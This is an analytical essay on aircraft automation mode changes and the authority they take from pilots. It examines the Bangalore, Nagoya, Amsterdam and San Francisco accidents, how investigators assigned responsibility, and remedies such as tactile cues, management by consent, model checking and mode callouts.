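The machine's overall reliability is a poor guide to p. In an invented example, a protection activates 1,000 times, 990 of them correctly, and pilots resist all ten false activations. If they also resist 1 per cent of the correct ones, or about ten, the machine is right in only half of the disagreements. If confused pilots resist 20 per cent of the correct ones, or 198, the machine is right in about 95 per cent of the disagreements. The case for letting pilots override a protection therefore depends on how well they can tell when it is wrong. Silent automation makes it harder for them to tell, which strengthens the case for letting the machine overrule them.

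Protections can still transfer authority, but some of these transfers are justified. There may be no time to ask a pilot's permission, but the system should still inform the pilot afterwards. Designers have to choose the signal with care, since Woods and Sarter warn that too much feedback can distract a crew from more serious work.

These objections call for a narrower claim. A mode change transfers authority without the supervisor's knowledge if it meets three conditions. First, it replaces a target or limit the supervisor chose, or cancels the effect of the supervisor's inputs. Second, it does so under a rule the supervisor did not know or could not have anticipated. Third, a competent supervisor would probably miss the change. The supervisor loses authority only over the quantity affected, and only until they can correct it.

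### Four cases

| Case | Who chose the target or limit now in force? | Can the pilot overrule it? | Has authority moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned level-off | The pilot | Yes | No |
| Speed-protection reversion | The designers | Yes, by taking over manually | Yes, and without the pilot's knowledge if the pilot does not know the rule |
| Autothrottle pushing the levers forward | The pilot, by selecting takeoff thrust | Yes, by disconnecting it | Control only, at the pilot's request |
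| Envelope protection with a hard limit | The designers | No | Yes, whether or not the pilot knows |

In a planned level-off, the automation changes mode to carry out the pilot's instruction. A pilot who has forgotten the instruction may be surprised, but the pilot still chose the altitude.

The speed reversion is harder to judge because the pilot has selected a climb that the aircraft cannot sustain. Nobody who selects a steep climb wants to stall, so most pilots would presumably approve of the change, which makes the transfer easy to justify. But a pilot who does not know about it may still promise a controller a rate of climb that the automation is no longer targeting.

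In the autothrottle case, the automatic mode change returns control to the pilot. The pilot starts the mode, and the autothrottle controls the levers until the change at 64 knots. Early in the takeoff roll, it resists a pilot who closes the levers without disconnecting it, as most pilots in the 1994 experiment did. The danger arises when a pilot acts as if the change had already happened.

A hard envelope limit can transfer authority without hiding the transfer from the pilot. A well-trained pilot may know exactly where the limit is and recognise when it takes effect. The pilot can plan around the limit but cannot exceed it, even in a rare emergency that the designers did not foresee.

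## What happened in the accidents, and who was held responsible?

In four airline accidents between 1990 and 2013, the crew came in to land with the automation in a mode they had not intended or did not understand. Three of the aircraft lost too much speed because their engines were at idle. In the fourth, the autopilot was commanding a climb while the pilot was trying to descend.

| Accident | Mode before | Mode after | From mode change to impact | Deaths |
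|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangalore 1990, Airbus A320 | Altitude capture, with the engines holding the airspeed | Open descent, with the engines at idle | 35 seconds | 92 of 146 |
| Nagoya 1994, Airbus A300-600R | Landing approach, flown by hand | Go-around | About 100 seconds | 264 of 271 |
| Amsterdam 2009, Boeing 737-800 | Autothrottle holding the selected airspeed | Autothrottle closing the throttles for touchdown | About 100 seconds | 9 of 135 |
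| San Francisco 2013, Boeing 777 | Autothrottle controlling the airspeed | Autothrottle hold, with nothing controlling the airspeed | About 80 seconds | 3 of 307 |

Under international rules, accident investigators work to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. They still publish a statement of cause, which is easy to read as a verdict.

### Bangalore: idle thrust on final approach

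On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 was approaching Bangalore in clear weather. Captain Fernandez was flying by hand, on his first check flight towards qualifying to command the A320. Captain Gopujkar, the check pilot, made the selections on the control panel. Bhat (1990), a high court judge, led the court of inquiry and set out its findings in *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN*.

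The aircraft was descending at a selected 1,000 feet per minute, and the autothrust (Airbus's term for autothrottle) was holding the approach speed of 132 knots. About 600 feet above the ground, altitude capture began, probably because Gopujkar had earlier set a target of about 3,300 feet above sea level, which was about 400 feet above the runway. Three seconds later, the mode changed to open descent, in which the engines stay at idle and the aircraft can hold its speed only by lowering its nose. Airliners routinely use this mode to descend from cruising height, but on final approach it leaves them with too little thrust.

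Sarter and Woods list three ways into open descent:

- selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob;
- pulling the speed knob while the aircraft is in a mode called expedite;
- selecting a lower altitude during altitude capture.

A pilot who pulls the altitude knob selects the mode deliberately. The mode also changes as a side effect when the pilot uses the speed knob or enters a new altitude during capture. Sarter and Woods attribute the accident to a new altitude entered during capture, and suggest that the pilot did not realise the capture had begun.

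The FAA's *Airbus A320-231*, an online case study, gives the heights and speeds that followed.

| Seconds before impact | Height above ground | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 600 feet | 136 knots | Altitude capture begins |
| 35 | 512 feet | Just above 132 knots | Fernandez asks for 700 feet per minute; thrust mode changes to idle |
| 28 | 400 feet | 129 knots | Automatic height call |
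| 24 | 300 feet | 125 knots | Gopujkar remarks that they are in open descent |
| 14 | 200 feet | 118 knots | Automatic height call |
| 12 | 175 feet | 114 knots | Stall protection takes effect |
| 7 | 125 feet | 106 knots | Automatic full thrust; Fernandez says "Hey, we are going down" |

The annunciator displayed idle thrust and open descent, and Gopujkar named the mode correctly about 11 seconds after the change. Bhat found that full thrust would still have saved the aircraft up to about ten seconds before impact, so the crew had roughly 15 seconds after Gopujkar's remark to push the thrust levers forward.

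They tried to change the mode instead. If the autopilot and both flight directors are off, the autothrust goes back to holding the airspeed. If even one flight director is on, the thrust stays at idle, because the designers assumed the pilot would follow the guidance bars to hold the speed. Fernandez switched off his flight director and no longer had bars to follow, but Gopujkar's stayed on. Fernandez raised the nose to stay on the approach path, and the airspeed fell by about a knot every second.

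Bhat thought that one of the pilots had probably pressed the button to switch off the second flight director, but that it had stayed on, confusing Gopujkar. Goswami, one of the court's technical assessors, disagreed because the button's light and the annunciator would have revealed such a failure, and Gopujkar had not mentioned one.

### What changed the mode?

The flight recorder did not store the altitude selected on the panel, so nobody could establish what Gopujkar had done. The Indian government thought he had probably meant to set a descent of 700 feet per minute but had turned the neighbouring knob and set an altitude of 700 feet. One pilot told the court that he had made the same mistake and had seen a French pilot make it in a simulator.

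Airbus proposed that Gopujkar had started to set 6,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned landing. In its account, this would have commanded a climb, so he flicked the knob back and overshot to a very low altitude. A small rise in the thrust command at that moment seemed to fit this account. So did Gopujkar's words, "Missed approach is...", after which a radio transmission drowned him out.

Two other assessors, Captains Rao and Gopal, rejected Airbus's theory. The thrust command is a pressure ratio, and on other A320 flights it had reached its new value almost at once when the pilots called for climb or go-around thrust. A climb at Bangalore should have produced a command of about 1.28 to 1.30, but the recorder showed a peak of 1.02. Goswami replied that the command rises gradually in an open climb, for the passengers' comfort, and that the second turn of the knob had cut the rise short.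 Bhat concluded that it was impossible to identify what had engaged the mode. The lower altitude is therefore the most likely explanation but unproven, although Sarter and Woods treat it as a fact.

Their account also differs from the inquiry's on two points that the recorder data settle. They write that the crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, but Gopujkar had mentioned the mode some 14 seconds earlier. They also write that the automation descended too fast in order to maintain the target speed, but the autopilot was off and the speed fell by 26 knots.

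The idea of an excessive descent may have come from the flight director's commands. Over about 27 seconds, the aircraft lost 377 feet and 26 knots, which means that drag exceeded thrust by about 12 per cent of its weight. By a rough calculation, the flight director would have commanded a descent of something like 1,600 feet per minute to hold 132 knots. Fernandez descended at about half that rate.

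These differences affect what the accident is evidence for. If the crew had learned which mode was active only ten seconds before impact, the accident would have been a simple failure of mode awareness. According to the inquiry, they were unaware of the mode for about 11 seconds, then knew it and spent the remaining time investigating it. Their lack of awareness of the airspeed, which neither mentioned, was more serious.

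Another A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The leading hypothesis, which the French investigators could not prove, was that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered 33 while the panel was in vertical speed mode, where 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent would have been less than 900 feet per minute.

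### Nagoya: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), from Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, concluded that he had accidentally triggered the go lever. The lever selects a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The thrust increased, and the aircraft rose above its approach path.

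The crew then engaged the autopilots with go-around mode still active. The captain told the first officer to push the control wheel forward to get back down, which he did, against strong resistance. Pushing the wheel moved the elevator to bring the nose down, but it did not disconnect the autopilot or cancel the mode. The autopilot responded by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface to which the elevator is attached, to its nose-up limit.

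The crew disconnected the autopilot after about half a minute but left the stabiliser where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection applied full thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and decided to go around after all. The aircraft pitched up to more than 50 degrees, stalled and fell. Only seven people survived, according to a letter the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) sent to the FAA that August.

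At Nagoya, the display showed the mode, and the captain noticed it and told the first officer that he was in go-around. The pilots did not know how to get out of it, or that the autopilot would counter their inputs on the control wheel, and no warning alerted them that the stabiliser was far out of position. Some pilots in the 1994 experiment also could not name a working way out of approach mode. In Woods and Sarter's terms, the mode was observable enough, but the automation was hard to direct.

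### Amsterdam and San Francisco: nobody controlling the speed

The Turkish Airlines 737 that crashed at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 had a faulty left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. At about 1,950 feet, it was reading minus 8 feet. The autothrottle used that reading and switched to the mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown. The autopilot in use relied on the right altimeter, which was working, and kept following the approach path.

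The annunciator displayed RETARD, which is correct for an aircraft about to touch down. But air traffic control had brought the crew in above the normal approach path, so they needed to slow down and descend steeply, and a working autothrottle would also have set idle thrust. The thrust differed from normal only when the aircraft reached its selected speed and the throttles stayed closed. The autopilot raised the nose to stay on the path, and the speed kept falling until the stick shaker went off at about 460 feet.

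The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, still engaged, closed the throttles again. By the time the crew applied full thrust, it was too late. The Dutch Safety Board thought the crew could have recovered if they had applied full thrust at once and kept it on.

At San Francisco on 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines 777 was too high on a visual approach. The pilot flying wanted to descend faster and selected a mode called flight level change. The altitude set on the panel was 3,000 feet, above the aircraft, so the autopilot started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into hold. Like the hold on the 737's take-off roll, this mode leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. The annunciator displayed HOLD, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

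The speed fell below the 137-knot target at about 500 feet, roughly 34 seconds before impact. The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, and started a go-around below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. As at Bangalore, one flight director was on and the other was off, and switching off both would have made the autothrottle control the airspeed again.

Idle thrust was misleading in all three slow approaches because it is often correct. An aircraft that is too high or too fast needs it, and the crew expect the automation to add thrust once the speed is right. The pilots had to notice that thrust had not increased while they were busy with the landing. The A320 pilots also had one less clue, because the thrust levers on that aircraft do not move when the autothrust changes the thrust.

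### How the investigators divided the cause

| Accident | Crew | Design | Training and manuals | Airline and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangalore | The whole of the probable cause | In the findings, but not in the cause | In the findings; the government rejected the main criticism | Not in the cause |
| Nagoya | Triggered the lever, continued the approach, took over late | Go lever easy to trigger; no warning about the stabiliser | Unclear manual; crew did not understand the autopilot | Airline had not fitted a modification; Airbus had not made it mandatory |
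| Amsterdam | Continued an unstable approach, missed the falling speed, recovered badly | A faulty altimeter could close the throttles | Manuals did not explain the link between altimeter and autothrottle | Air traffic control's late turn towards the runway |
| San Francisco | The whole of the probable cause | Complex automation, as a contributing factor | Inadequate manual and training, as contributing factors | Fatigue and poor supervision by the instructor, as contributing factors |

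Bhat found that the probable cause of the Bangalore accident was the pilots' failure to act on the throttles "in spite of knowing that the plane was in idle/open descent mode". The government accepted this but offered its own version, which also did not mention the aircraft's design. In that version, the pilots failed to monitor their speed, probably because they were trying to work out why the aircraft was in that mode.

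In its 85 findings, the court of inquiry also criticised the A320 for displaying open descent mode in green close to the ground, where the mode was dangerous, and for giving no warning when the autothrust reduced the engines to idle on approach. It noted that the thrust levers did not move and that the two sidesticks were not linked. Rao and Gopal argued that with linked controls, Gopujkar would have felt Fernandez pulling back from about 14 seconds before impact, when full thrust could still have saved them. Some pilots had worried about the design before the accident. In September 1989, Captain Steve Last, who chaired an international pilots' committee on aircraft design, told a conference that he had considerable reservations about how much the A320 relied on automation to manage speed.

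*Indian Airlines Accident Report*, an online edition from India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2022), reproduces the government's reply to each finding. The government agreed that there was no warning of idle thrust. It referred the green display, the levers and the sidesticks to Airbus, but added that a conference of A320 operators had supported fixed levers. It rejected the finding that simulator training had left out the dangers of entering open descent near the ground, arguing that every crew uses this mode to descend from cruise and learns to watch the speed. However, using the mode safely at 20,000 feet does not necessarily give a pilot practice in getting out of it at 500 feet.

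The Japanese commission that investigated the Nagoya accident listed design and organisational failures among the causes. The airline had not fitted a modification that would have made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard on the wheel. FlightGlobal reported that the investigators blamed both Airbus and China Airlines. A later Japanese case study, *China Airlines Airbus A300-600R (Flight 140) Misses Landing*, however, lists the first officer's mistake as the direct cause and the technical and corporate problems as indirect causes.

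The Dutch Safety Board's main conclusion, published in 2010, listed the altimeter and the autothrottle before the crew. The NTSB's 2014 report on the San Francisco accident named only the crew's actions in the probable cause and listed the complexity of the automation first among the contributing factors.

Some of this contrast comes from the format. The NTSB separates a probable cause from contributing factors, which puts whatever happened last, usually in the cockpit, first. The Dutch board wrote its conclusion as a sequence of events, so the equipment fault came first. Reading only the opening sentence of each would make the investigators' disagreement about automation seem much larger than it was.

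Who appears responsible depends partly on which "what ifs" investigators consider. The Indian government listed four things the pilots could have done that would have prevented the Bangalore crash: setting the correct descent rate, setting the go-around altitude, switching off both flight directors, and applying full thrust in time. The findings would equally support a list of things Airbus could have done, such as adding a warning of idle thrust near the ground. Investigators have a reason to prefer the pilots' list, because they can calculate that an aircraft with full thrust would have cleared the ground, but can only guess how a crew would have responded to a warning that did not exist. The claims about the pilots are therefore easier to prove, but that doesn't make the pilots' actions more important as causes.

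### Did the pilots take the blame for the machine?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often misplace responsibility when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability, although she thinks these perceptions can influence official reports and the law.

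Her main example from aviation is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls reverted to a mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. One of the pilots pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft, which hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. The French investigators described problems with feedback and training as well as the crew's response, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Readers of one typical news story learned only in the second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

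Elish also suggests that this happens because regulators certify the autopilot but not its interaction with the pilot. They treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the interaction fails while the autopilot meets its certification requirements, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer rather than the technicians. Elish notes two differences from the Air France case. The overdoses came to light slowly, so investigators had found the fault before the public heard about them. The technicians also could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported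 pain, whereas the Air France pilots had information they could in principle have used.

If she is right about the second difference, a poor display may be worse for a pilot's reputation than no display. A pilot who had no indication of a mode change is plainly not at fault, but one who had a few green letters on a screen can expect an investigator to ask why they did not read them or, as at Bangalore, why they read them and did not act.

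Of the four accidents, Bangalore best fits Elish's argument. The court identified several weaknesses in the design, yet the probable cause names only the two pilots, both of whom died. The government endorsed that probable cause, and it also owned the airline and the airport. It rejected the court's finding that a landing guidance system at Bangalore would most probably have prevented the accident. It also did not accept the court's first recommendation in the *Indian Airlines Accident Report*, published by India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, that accident investigators should be totally independent of the aviation regulator. So the emphasis on the pilots protected several organisations as well as the technology. The design was still criticised, however, and Airbus changed it.

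San Francisco partly fits Elish's pattern, since the NTSB's probable cause consists entirely of the crew's actions, but the same paragraph criticises Boeing's automation and manuals. Nagoya and Amsterdam fit poorly, because the investigators in both cases gave equipment and organisations a prominent place. A Japanese court divided responsibility for Nagoya differently in 2003, when it ordered China Airlines to pay about 5 billion yen in compensation and cleared Airbus of liability. That ruling is close to Elish's pattern if "operator" can mean an airline.

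These findings are an imperfect test, since Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly in the press and soon after an accident. Australian Aviation's *Bangalore Airbus Accident Report* (1990) appeared before the inquiry had finished, under the headline "Airbus Expects No Fault in Bangalore Crash". FlightGlobal's story on Nagoya, which named both companies, appeared only after the final report in 1996. This order fits Elish's prediction, but two articles about different accidents are weak evidence. A proper test would compare early coverage with the final report for each accident in a sample.

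The idea is also hard to apply, because blame is misplaced only if it exceeds the operator's real share, and Elish offers no way of measuring that share. The Bangalore pilots had working engines, an accurate speed display and thrust levers within reach, so they had more than "limited" control, at least until ten seconds before impact. The double bind that Woods described doesn't apply well to them either, because they had full authority to push the levers. But two experienced pilots overlooked the same falling speed for about 26 seconds, and crews at Amsterdam and San Francisco later did much the same in different aircraft. As in the simulator studies, a mistake that many pilots make suggests a problem with the task as well as with the pilots. It seems fair to say that the Bangalore pilots made a serious error, and that the probable cause was incomplete because it left out the design that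 made the error easy.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study the flights that ended badly. The 737 that crashed at Amsterdam had suffered the same altimeter problem on two of its previous eight landings, and had landed safely both times. Investigators learned of this after the crash because the flight recorder still held data from those landings. If the aircraft had landed safely a third time, there would have been no investigation, and the earlier events would probably have remained unknown outside the airline.

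Accident reports therefore cannot show how likely a mode change is to end in a crash. Nobody knows how often an A320 crew entered open descent unintentionally near the ground and recovered by pushing the thrust levers forward. Damage was rare in the Dutch survey, which suggests that such recoveries are common.

The same problem affects any pattern across accidents. At Bangalore, Amsterdam and San Francisco, one of the pilots was under training or on a check flight with a more senior colleague. Three accidents cannot show that such flights are especially prone to mode problems unless we also know how many ordinary flights carry such a crew. If they are more prone, the reason may be that each pilot relies on the other to watch the speed. The choice of accidents also adds bias, because these four are famous partly for their mode problems.

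Even a thorough investigation may not establish what the pilots understood. The pilots died at Bangalore, Nagoya and Amsterdam, and the recorders captured their words and control inputs but not what they believed. Rao and Gopal, who had nearly 40,000 flying hours between them, could hardly believe that two experienced pilots would calmly ignore a falling airspeed, so they raised the possibility of a computer fault. Goswami found no sign of one in the data. An Airbus test pilot told the court that both pilots on the flight seemed to have made a similar mistake at the same time, and that probably nobody would ever know why.

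## What has reduced mode surprises in aviation?

After the Nagoya accident, the FAA set up a team to study how pilots work with cockpit automation. In FAA (1996), the team identified poor mode awareness as an important weakness. It pointed to equipment with too many modes, annunciations that did not stand out, indirect mode changes, and names and logic that differed between aircraft types. In PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, including Sarter and Woods, reviewed what had changed. The group found that manufacturers had improved some displays and airlines had put more emphasis on modes in training and procedures, but it judged these remedies "only partially successful".

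Investigators had cited mode selection errors in 27 per cent of the accidents the group reviewed, and airlines told the group that indirect mode changes were common. Neither finding shows whether the problem had grown or shrunk since 1996. The airline accident rate was at a record low, but that doesn't show that crews were managing modes better, because aircraft systems, training, procedures and safety data had all improved over the same period.

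A few of the remedies below have results from simulators or from observers on ordinary flights, but none has a before-and-after count of mode surprises in airline service.

| Remedy | Best evidence | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Touch cues | Simulator experiment, 21 pilots | More changes noticed, and sooner |
| Asking the pilot's approval | Simulator experiment, 30 pilots | Pilots often let unsuitable actions through |
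| Calling out mode changes | Trials and observed flights | Better awareness, but crews drop callouts when busy |
| Briefing and anticipating modes | Observed flights | Crews who did more of it avoided confusion |
| Formal comparison and model checking | Analysis of known incidents | Flaws in a design, with no pilots involved |
| Training | Surveys and expert judgement | How prepared pilots felt |
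| Fewer modes, clearer displays, certification rules | Mostly expert judgement | No effect on surprises in service |

### Fewer modes and clearer displays

An autopilot with fewer modes has a simpler transition rule, so pilots have less to learn and keep track of. PARC/CAST recommended that designers reduce the number and complexity of modes as pilots experience them, but found that they had rarely done so. Manufacturers tend to add new functions while keeping the existing ones, and the group suggested discarding those that had become obsolete. It did not object to complexity hidden from the crew, and its example of good design was the fly-by-wire flight control system, which is very complex inside but usually simple to operate.

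An airline can get part of this benefit without new equipment by telling its pilots not to use certain modes, and some airlines do, according to Flight Safety Foundation. The 2004 crash of a Pinnacle Airlines jet shows why. The crew climbed to 41,000 feet in vertical speed mode, which US investigators called a misuse of automation, and the jet arrived with critically little energy. But a ban would also take away a useful option, because observers on ordinary flights found that pilots regularly needed basic modes such as vertical speed to comply with clearances that the more automated modes could not easily handle.

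Manufacturers have also tried to make the annunciator harder to overlook. On some newer aircraft, the selected targets appear only on the main flight display, so that pilots look there and not at the mode control panel. Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* describes a display that shows a newly active mode in inverse green and black for ten seconds. If the autopilot has reverted because it lost the data it needed, the display instead shows a flashing amber annunciation, which alerts the pilot to the change and gives a clue to its cause. The ten-second highlight is less promising, because the similar green box on the Boeing 747-400 seemed to do little to attract pilots' eyes.

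A vertical situation display draws the aircraft's path from the side, with the terrain and altitude limits ahead, so the pilot can see where the aircraft will level off or start down. This should help with VNAV, since many of the pilots Sarter and Woods surveyed could not picture the path that the computer had calculated. It also helps a pilot who has misread the mode, because the display shows when the aircraft's path will climb through the cleared altitude.

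However, the drawing is wrong if the calculation behind it is wrong. One airline told PARC/CAST about an FMS that could not correctly handle a simple instruction to reach a given altitude by a given point during the cruise. Pilots could enter the restriction in the usual way, and it looked correct at a glance, but the resulting projection and guidance were wrong. Displaying the wrong path clearly might make a crew more confident in it.

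### Touch cues

A vibration can alert a pilot who is looking elsewhere. Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested this in *Good vibrations* with 21 flight instructors, who averaged more than 600 flying hours. During simulated flights, a third of them received visual cues about changes in the automation, a third received vibrations from a pager-like device on the wrist, and a third received both.

Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that pilots with only visual cues noticed 83 per cent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Pilots wearing the device responded to one type of event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about a second faster.

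The benefit of the vibrating device varied with workload and phase of flight. At most, pilots with the device detected 40 per cent more signals than pilots relying on the displays. If those with the device detected nearly every signal, the others must have detected only about 70 per cent in those conditions. Vibration therefore seems to have helped most where the displays worked worst.

Each group had only seven pilots, and none of them wore the device through a long airline schedule. Some missed a vibration while doing another task with the same arm, and Sarter warned that the aircraft's own vibration might mask the signal. Pilots might also get used to it, since a device that signalled every mode change would buzz dozens of times on a trip when nothing was wrong. Designers could limit it to changes that nobody selected, but many of those are routine too.

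A buzz also can't explain the new mode, so touch cues are good for alerting pilots to a change but do little to help them understand it. A buzz would not have helped the pilots in the 747 study who looked at the annunciator but did not act on it.

Sarter and Mark Nikolic also tested cues in peripheral vision, which may have been less effective than vibration but worked far better than the usual indications. Airliners already use touch for one urgent warning, the stick shaker. Guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, includes tactile signals among the elements a designer should consider for a crew alerting system.

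### Asking the pilot first

Pilots generally prefer automation that waits for their approval (management by consent) to automation that acts unless they veto it (management by exception). In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most of those who preferred consent said their main reason was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload, or considered the task less critical. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2 per cent said that automation had surprised them.

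Consent protects a pilot only if the pilot can recognise a bad proposal. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguished two ways in which a proposal can be bad. In a goal conflict, the controller's clearance contains aims that don't fit together, such as a descent too steep for the speed the controller wants. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is reasonable but the automation carries it out in an unsuitable way, for instance by dropping a later altitude limit. (Both examples are invented.)

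Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, then had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulator descents, each containing a conflict of one kind or the other. The pilots often failed to detect the conflict and so did not reject or correct what the automation proposed. They did worse when time was short and were especially poor at detecting implementation conflicts.

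A pilot can find a goal conflict by thinking about the clearance and the aircraft. To find an implementation conflict, the pilot also has to know how the automation will interpret the clearance, and pilots in the earlier experiments lacked that knowledge. So consent works least well against the actions most likely to surprise the pilot.

Billings worried that consent would become perfunctory, which is more likely because harmful changes are rare. A pilot asked to approve every change would almost always be right to say yes, and so would have little reason to think hard about the next one.

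The weakness of management by exception is that pilots have to notice a change before they can veto it, and they often do not look. Management by consent stops more unwanted changes only if pilots who are asked approve bad changes less often than pilots who are not asked miss them. The 2001 experiment did not settle this, because all its pilots worked under management by consent. Asking for consent also takes time, which matters when the change is a speed protection or an altitude capture. It suits decisions that can wait, such as loading a new route.

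### Finding states that look the same

Designers can look for some mode surprises before anyone flies the aircraft. Degani and Heymann start with a description of the machine's states and transitions, the pilot's tasks, the display, and what the pilot knows about the machine from manuals and training. They use the display and the pilot's knowledge to build the pilot's model of the machine, which is simpler than the machine itself. They then run this model alongside the machine's own model through every possible sequence of events.

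The pilot's mental model can be much simpler than the machine without causing trouble, because a pilot doesn't need to distinguish states that make no difference to the task. A mismatch matters if the pilot thinks the machine is in a significantly different mode than it is, if the machine can make a change that the pilot's model leaves out, or if the pilot expects a change that the machine will not make. A common cause is two states that look the same on the display but respond differently to the same event.

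Here is an invented autopilot with four states. The last three columns give the state that follows each event.

| State | Display | Aircraft nears selected altitude | Aircraft reaches selected altitude | Pilot turns vertical speed wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited climb | V/S | Capture | Hold | Limited climb |
| Unlimited climb | V/S | Unlimited climb | Unlimited climb | Unlimited climb |
| Capture | CAP | Capture | Hold | Unlimited climb |
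| Hold | HOLD | Hold | Hold | Hold |

Of the six possible pairs among the four states, only limited climb and unlimited climb share a display. Turning the wheel changes neither state, so it causes no difficulty. When the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, it levels off if the climb is limited but keeps climbing past it if the climb is unlimited. The pilot sees V/S in both cases and cannot tell which will happen.

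To check whether a pilot could be surprised in this way, the analyst starts both models in the same state. The aircraft is in a limited climb, and the pilot's model has a single V/S state that always leads to levelling off. Three events are then enough to produce the surprise. First, the aircraft nears its selected altitude, and both models move to capture. Second, the pilot turns the wheel to adjust the climb. The display returns to V/S, so the pilot expects the aircraft to level off, but the machine is now in an unlimited climb. Third, the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, where the pilot's model moves to hold but the aircraft keeps climbing.

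Two states that look alike may respond to an event by moving to two further states that also look alike but differ later on. The analyst then has to check the new pair as well, and continue until no more turn up. On the Boeing 747-400, the 60 or so mode combinations in use would make about 1,770 pairs, before counting hidden quantities such as the altitude at which a capture began. Checking them all by hand would be tedious, but a computer can do it easily.

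The designer could fix the invented autopilot by making the display show a symbol whenever the climb has a limit. The two climbs would then look different, and the design would pass the check. But the check only establishes whether the display contains enough information for the pilot, not whether the pilot will notice it. Palmer's captain had a similar indication and still flew through his altitude.

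Another repair would change the machine so that turning the wheel during a capture led back to a limited climb. No other state would then lead to an unlimited climb, so the designer could remove that state. But the aircraft would still be near its selected altitude, so it would immediately start another capture, and the pilot's new climb rate would last only a moment.

### A computer search for a known surprise

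Rushby automated a comparison of this kind for Palmer's altitude-capture incident. He described the autopilot with two variables: which of four pitch modes was active, and whether altitude capture was armed. The pilot's model had one variable, whether the climb had a limit. For the two to agree, the pilot had to believe in a limit exactly when

capture is armed, or ALT CAP is the active pitch mode.

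A program called Murφ then tried the possible events in different orders, checking after each event that this condition still held. In 0.24 seconds on an ordinary 1990s computer, it found a sequence that violated the condition and matched Palmer's incident: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the target altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed.

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had analysed the same logic by hand and suggested a repair. Rushby tested that repair and then made further changes.

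| Version of the autopilot | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Original | Selecting vertical speed during ALT CAP removes the limit |
| Capture stays armed until the aircraft levels off | Selecting altitude hold cancels the capture, but the pilot thinks it is still armed |
| Altitude hold no longer cancels the capture | Pressing the capture button during ALT CAP seems to cancel the capture, but the aircraft still levels off |
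| The capture button does nothing during ALT CAP | No mismatch in any of the seven states the model could reach |

Rushby knew about the incident when he wrote the pilot's model, so finding it again mainly shows that the method works. The second row is better evidence of the method's value, because the search found a new problem that two specialists had not reported when they examined the logic by hand and proposed a sensible change. They had warned, though, that their change might conflict with other aims of the autopilot and might make the pitch modes switch back and forth too quickly.

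Rushby also modeled a pilot who sometimes forgot whether the capture was armed. When a light showed the capture's state and the pilot checked it before every action, the search found no action whose result would surprise the pilot. Real pilots do not check so reliably, and Rushby acknowledged that his method left out attention and the difficulty of recalling the right mental model.

Model checking can cover every sequence of events in a simplified machine, many more than a test pilot can try in a realistic one. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined model checking with a simulation of pilots and aircraft over time to find surprises early in design. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review many similar methods in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. They note that a formal proof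 applies to a suitably scaled model of the system, so any feature the analyst leaves out goes unchecked. The results concern designs on paper, and no airline has reported fewer surprises because of them.

### Calling out and anticipating mode changes

Airlines can change what crews do much faster than manufacturers can change aircraft. Airbus and Boeing both recommend that pilots announce mode changes aloud, but leave each airline to write its own procedure. In 2016, an FAA advisory committee adopted *Recommendation 16-3*, which compares announcing each change, pointing to it, checking it silently, and combining these methods.

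The evidence on callouts is mixed. In trials, crews who called out every mode change were more aware of which modes were active. On ordinary flights, crews missed callouts or deliberately left them out when they were busy, especially near airports. Some airlines that had required a callout for every change went back to their earlier procedures or required fewer callouts. Busy crews are presumably also more likely to miss a mode change, so they tend to omit callouts when callouts would be most useful.

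A callout can also become a thoughtless habit, as it apparently had for crews on the Amsterdam–London flights who announced modes before looking. Silent checking avoids the chatter, but neither a colleague nor an examiner can tell whether the pilot has done it. The committee thought it might work best for crews to check silently when a change was briefed and expected, and to call out unexpected changes and those at critical moments, such as an abandoned landing. This sounds sensible, but a crew has to notice an unexpected change before announcing it.

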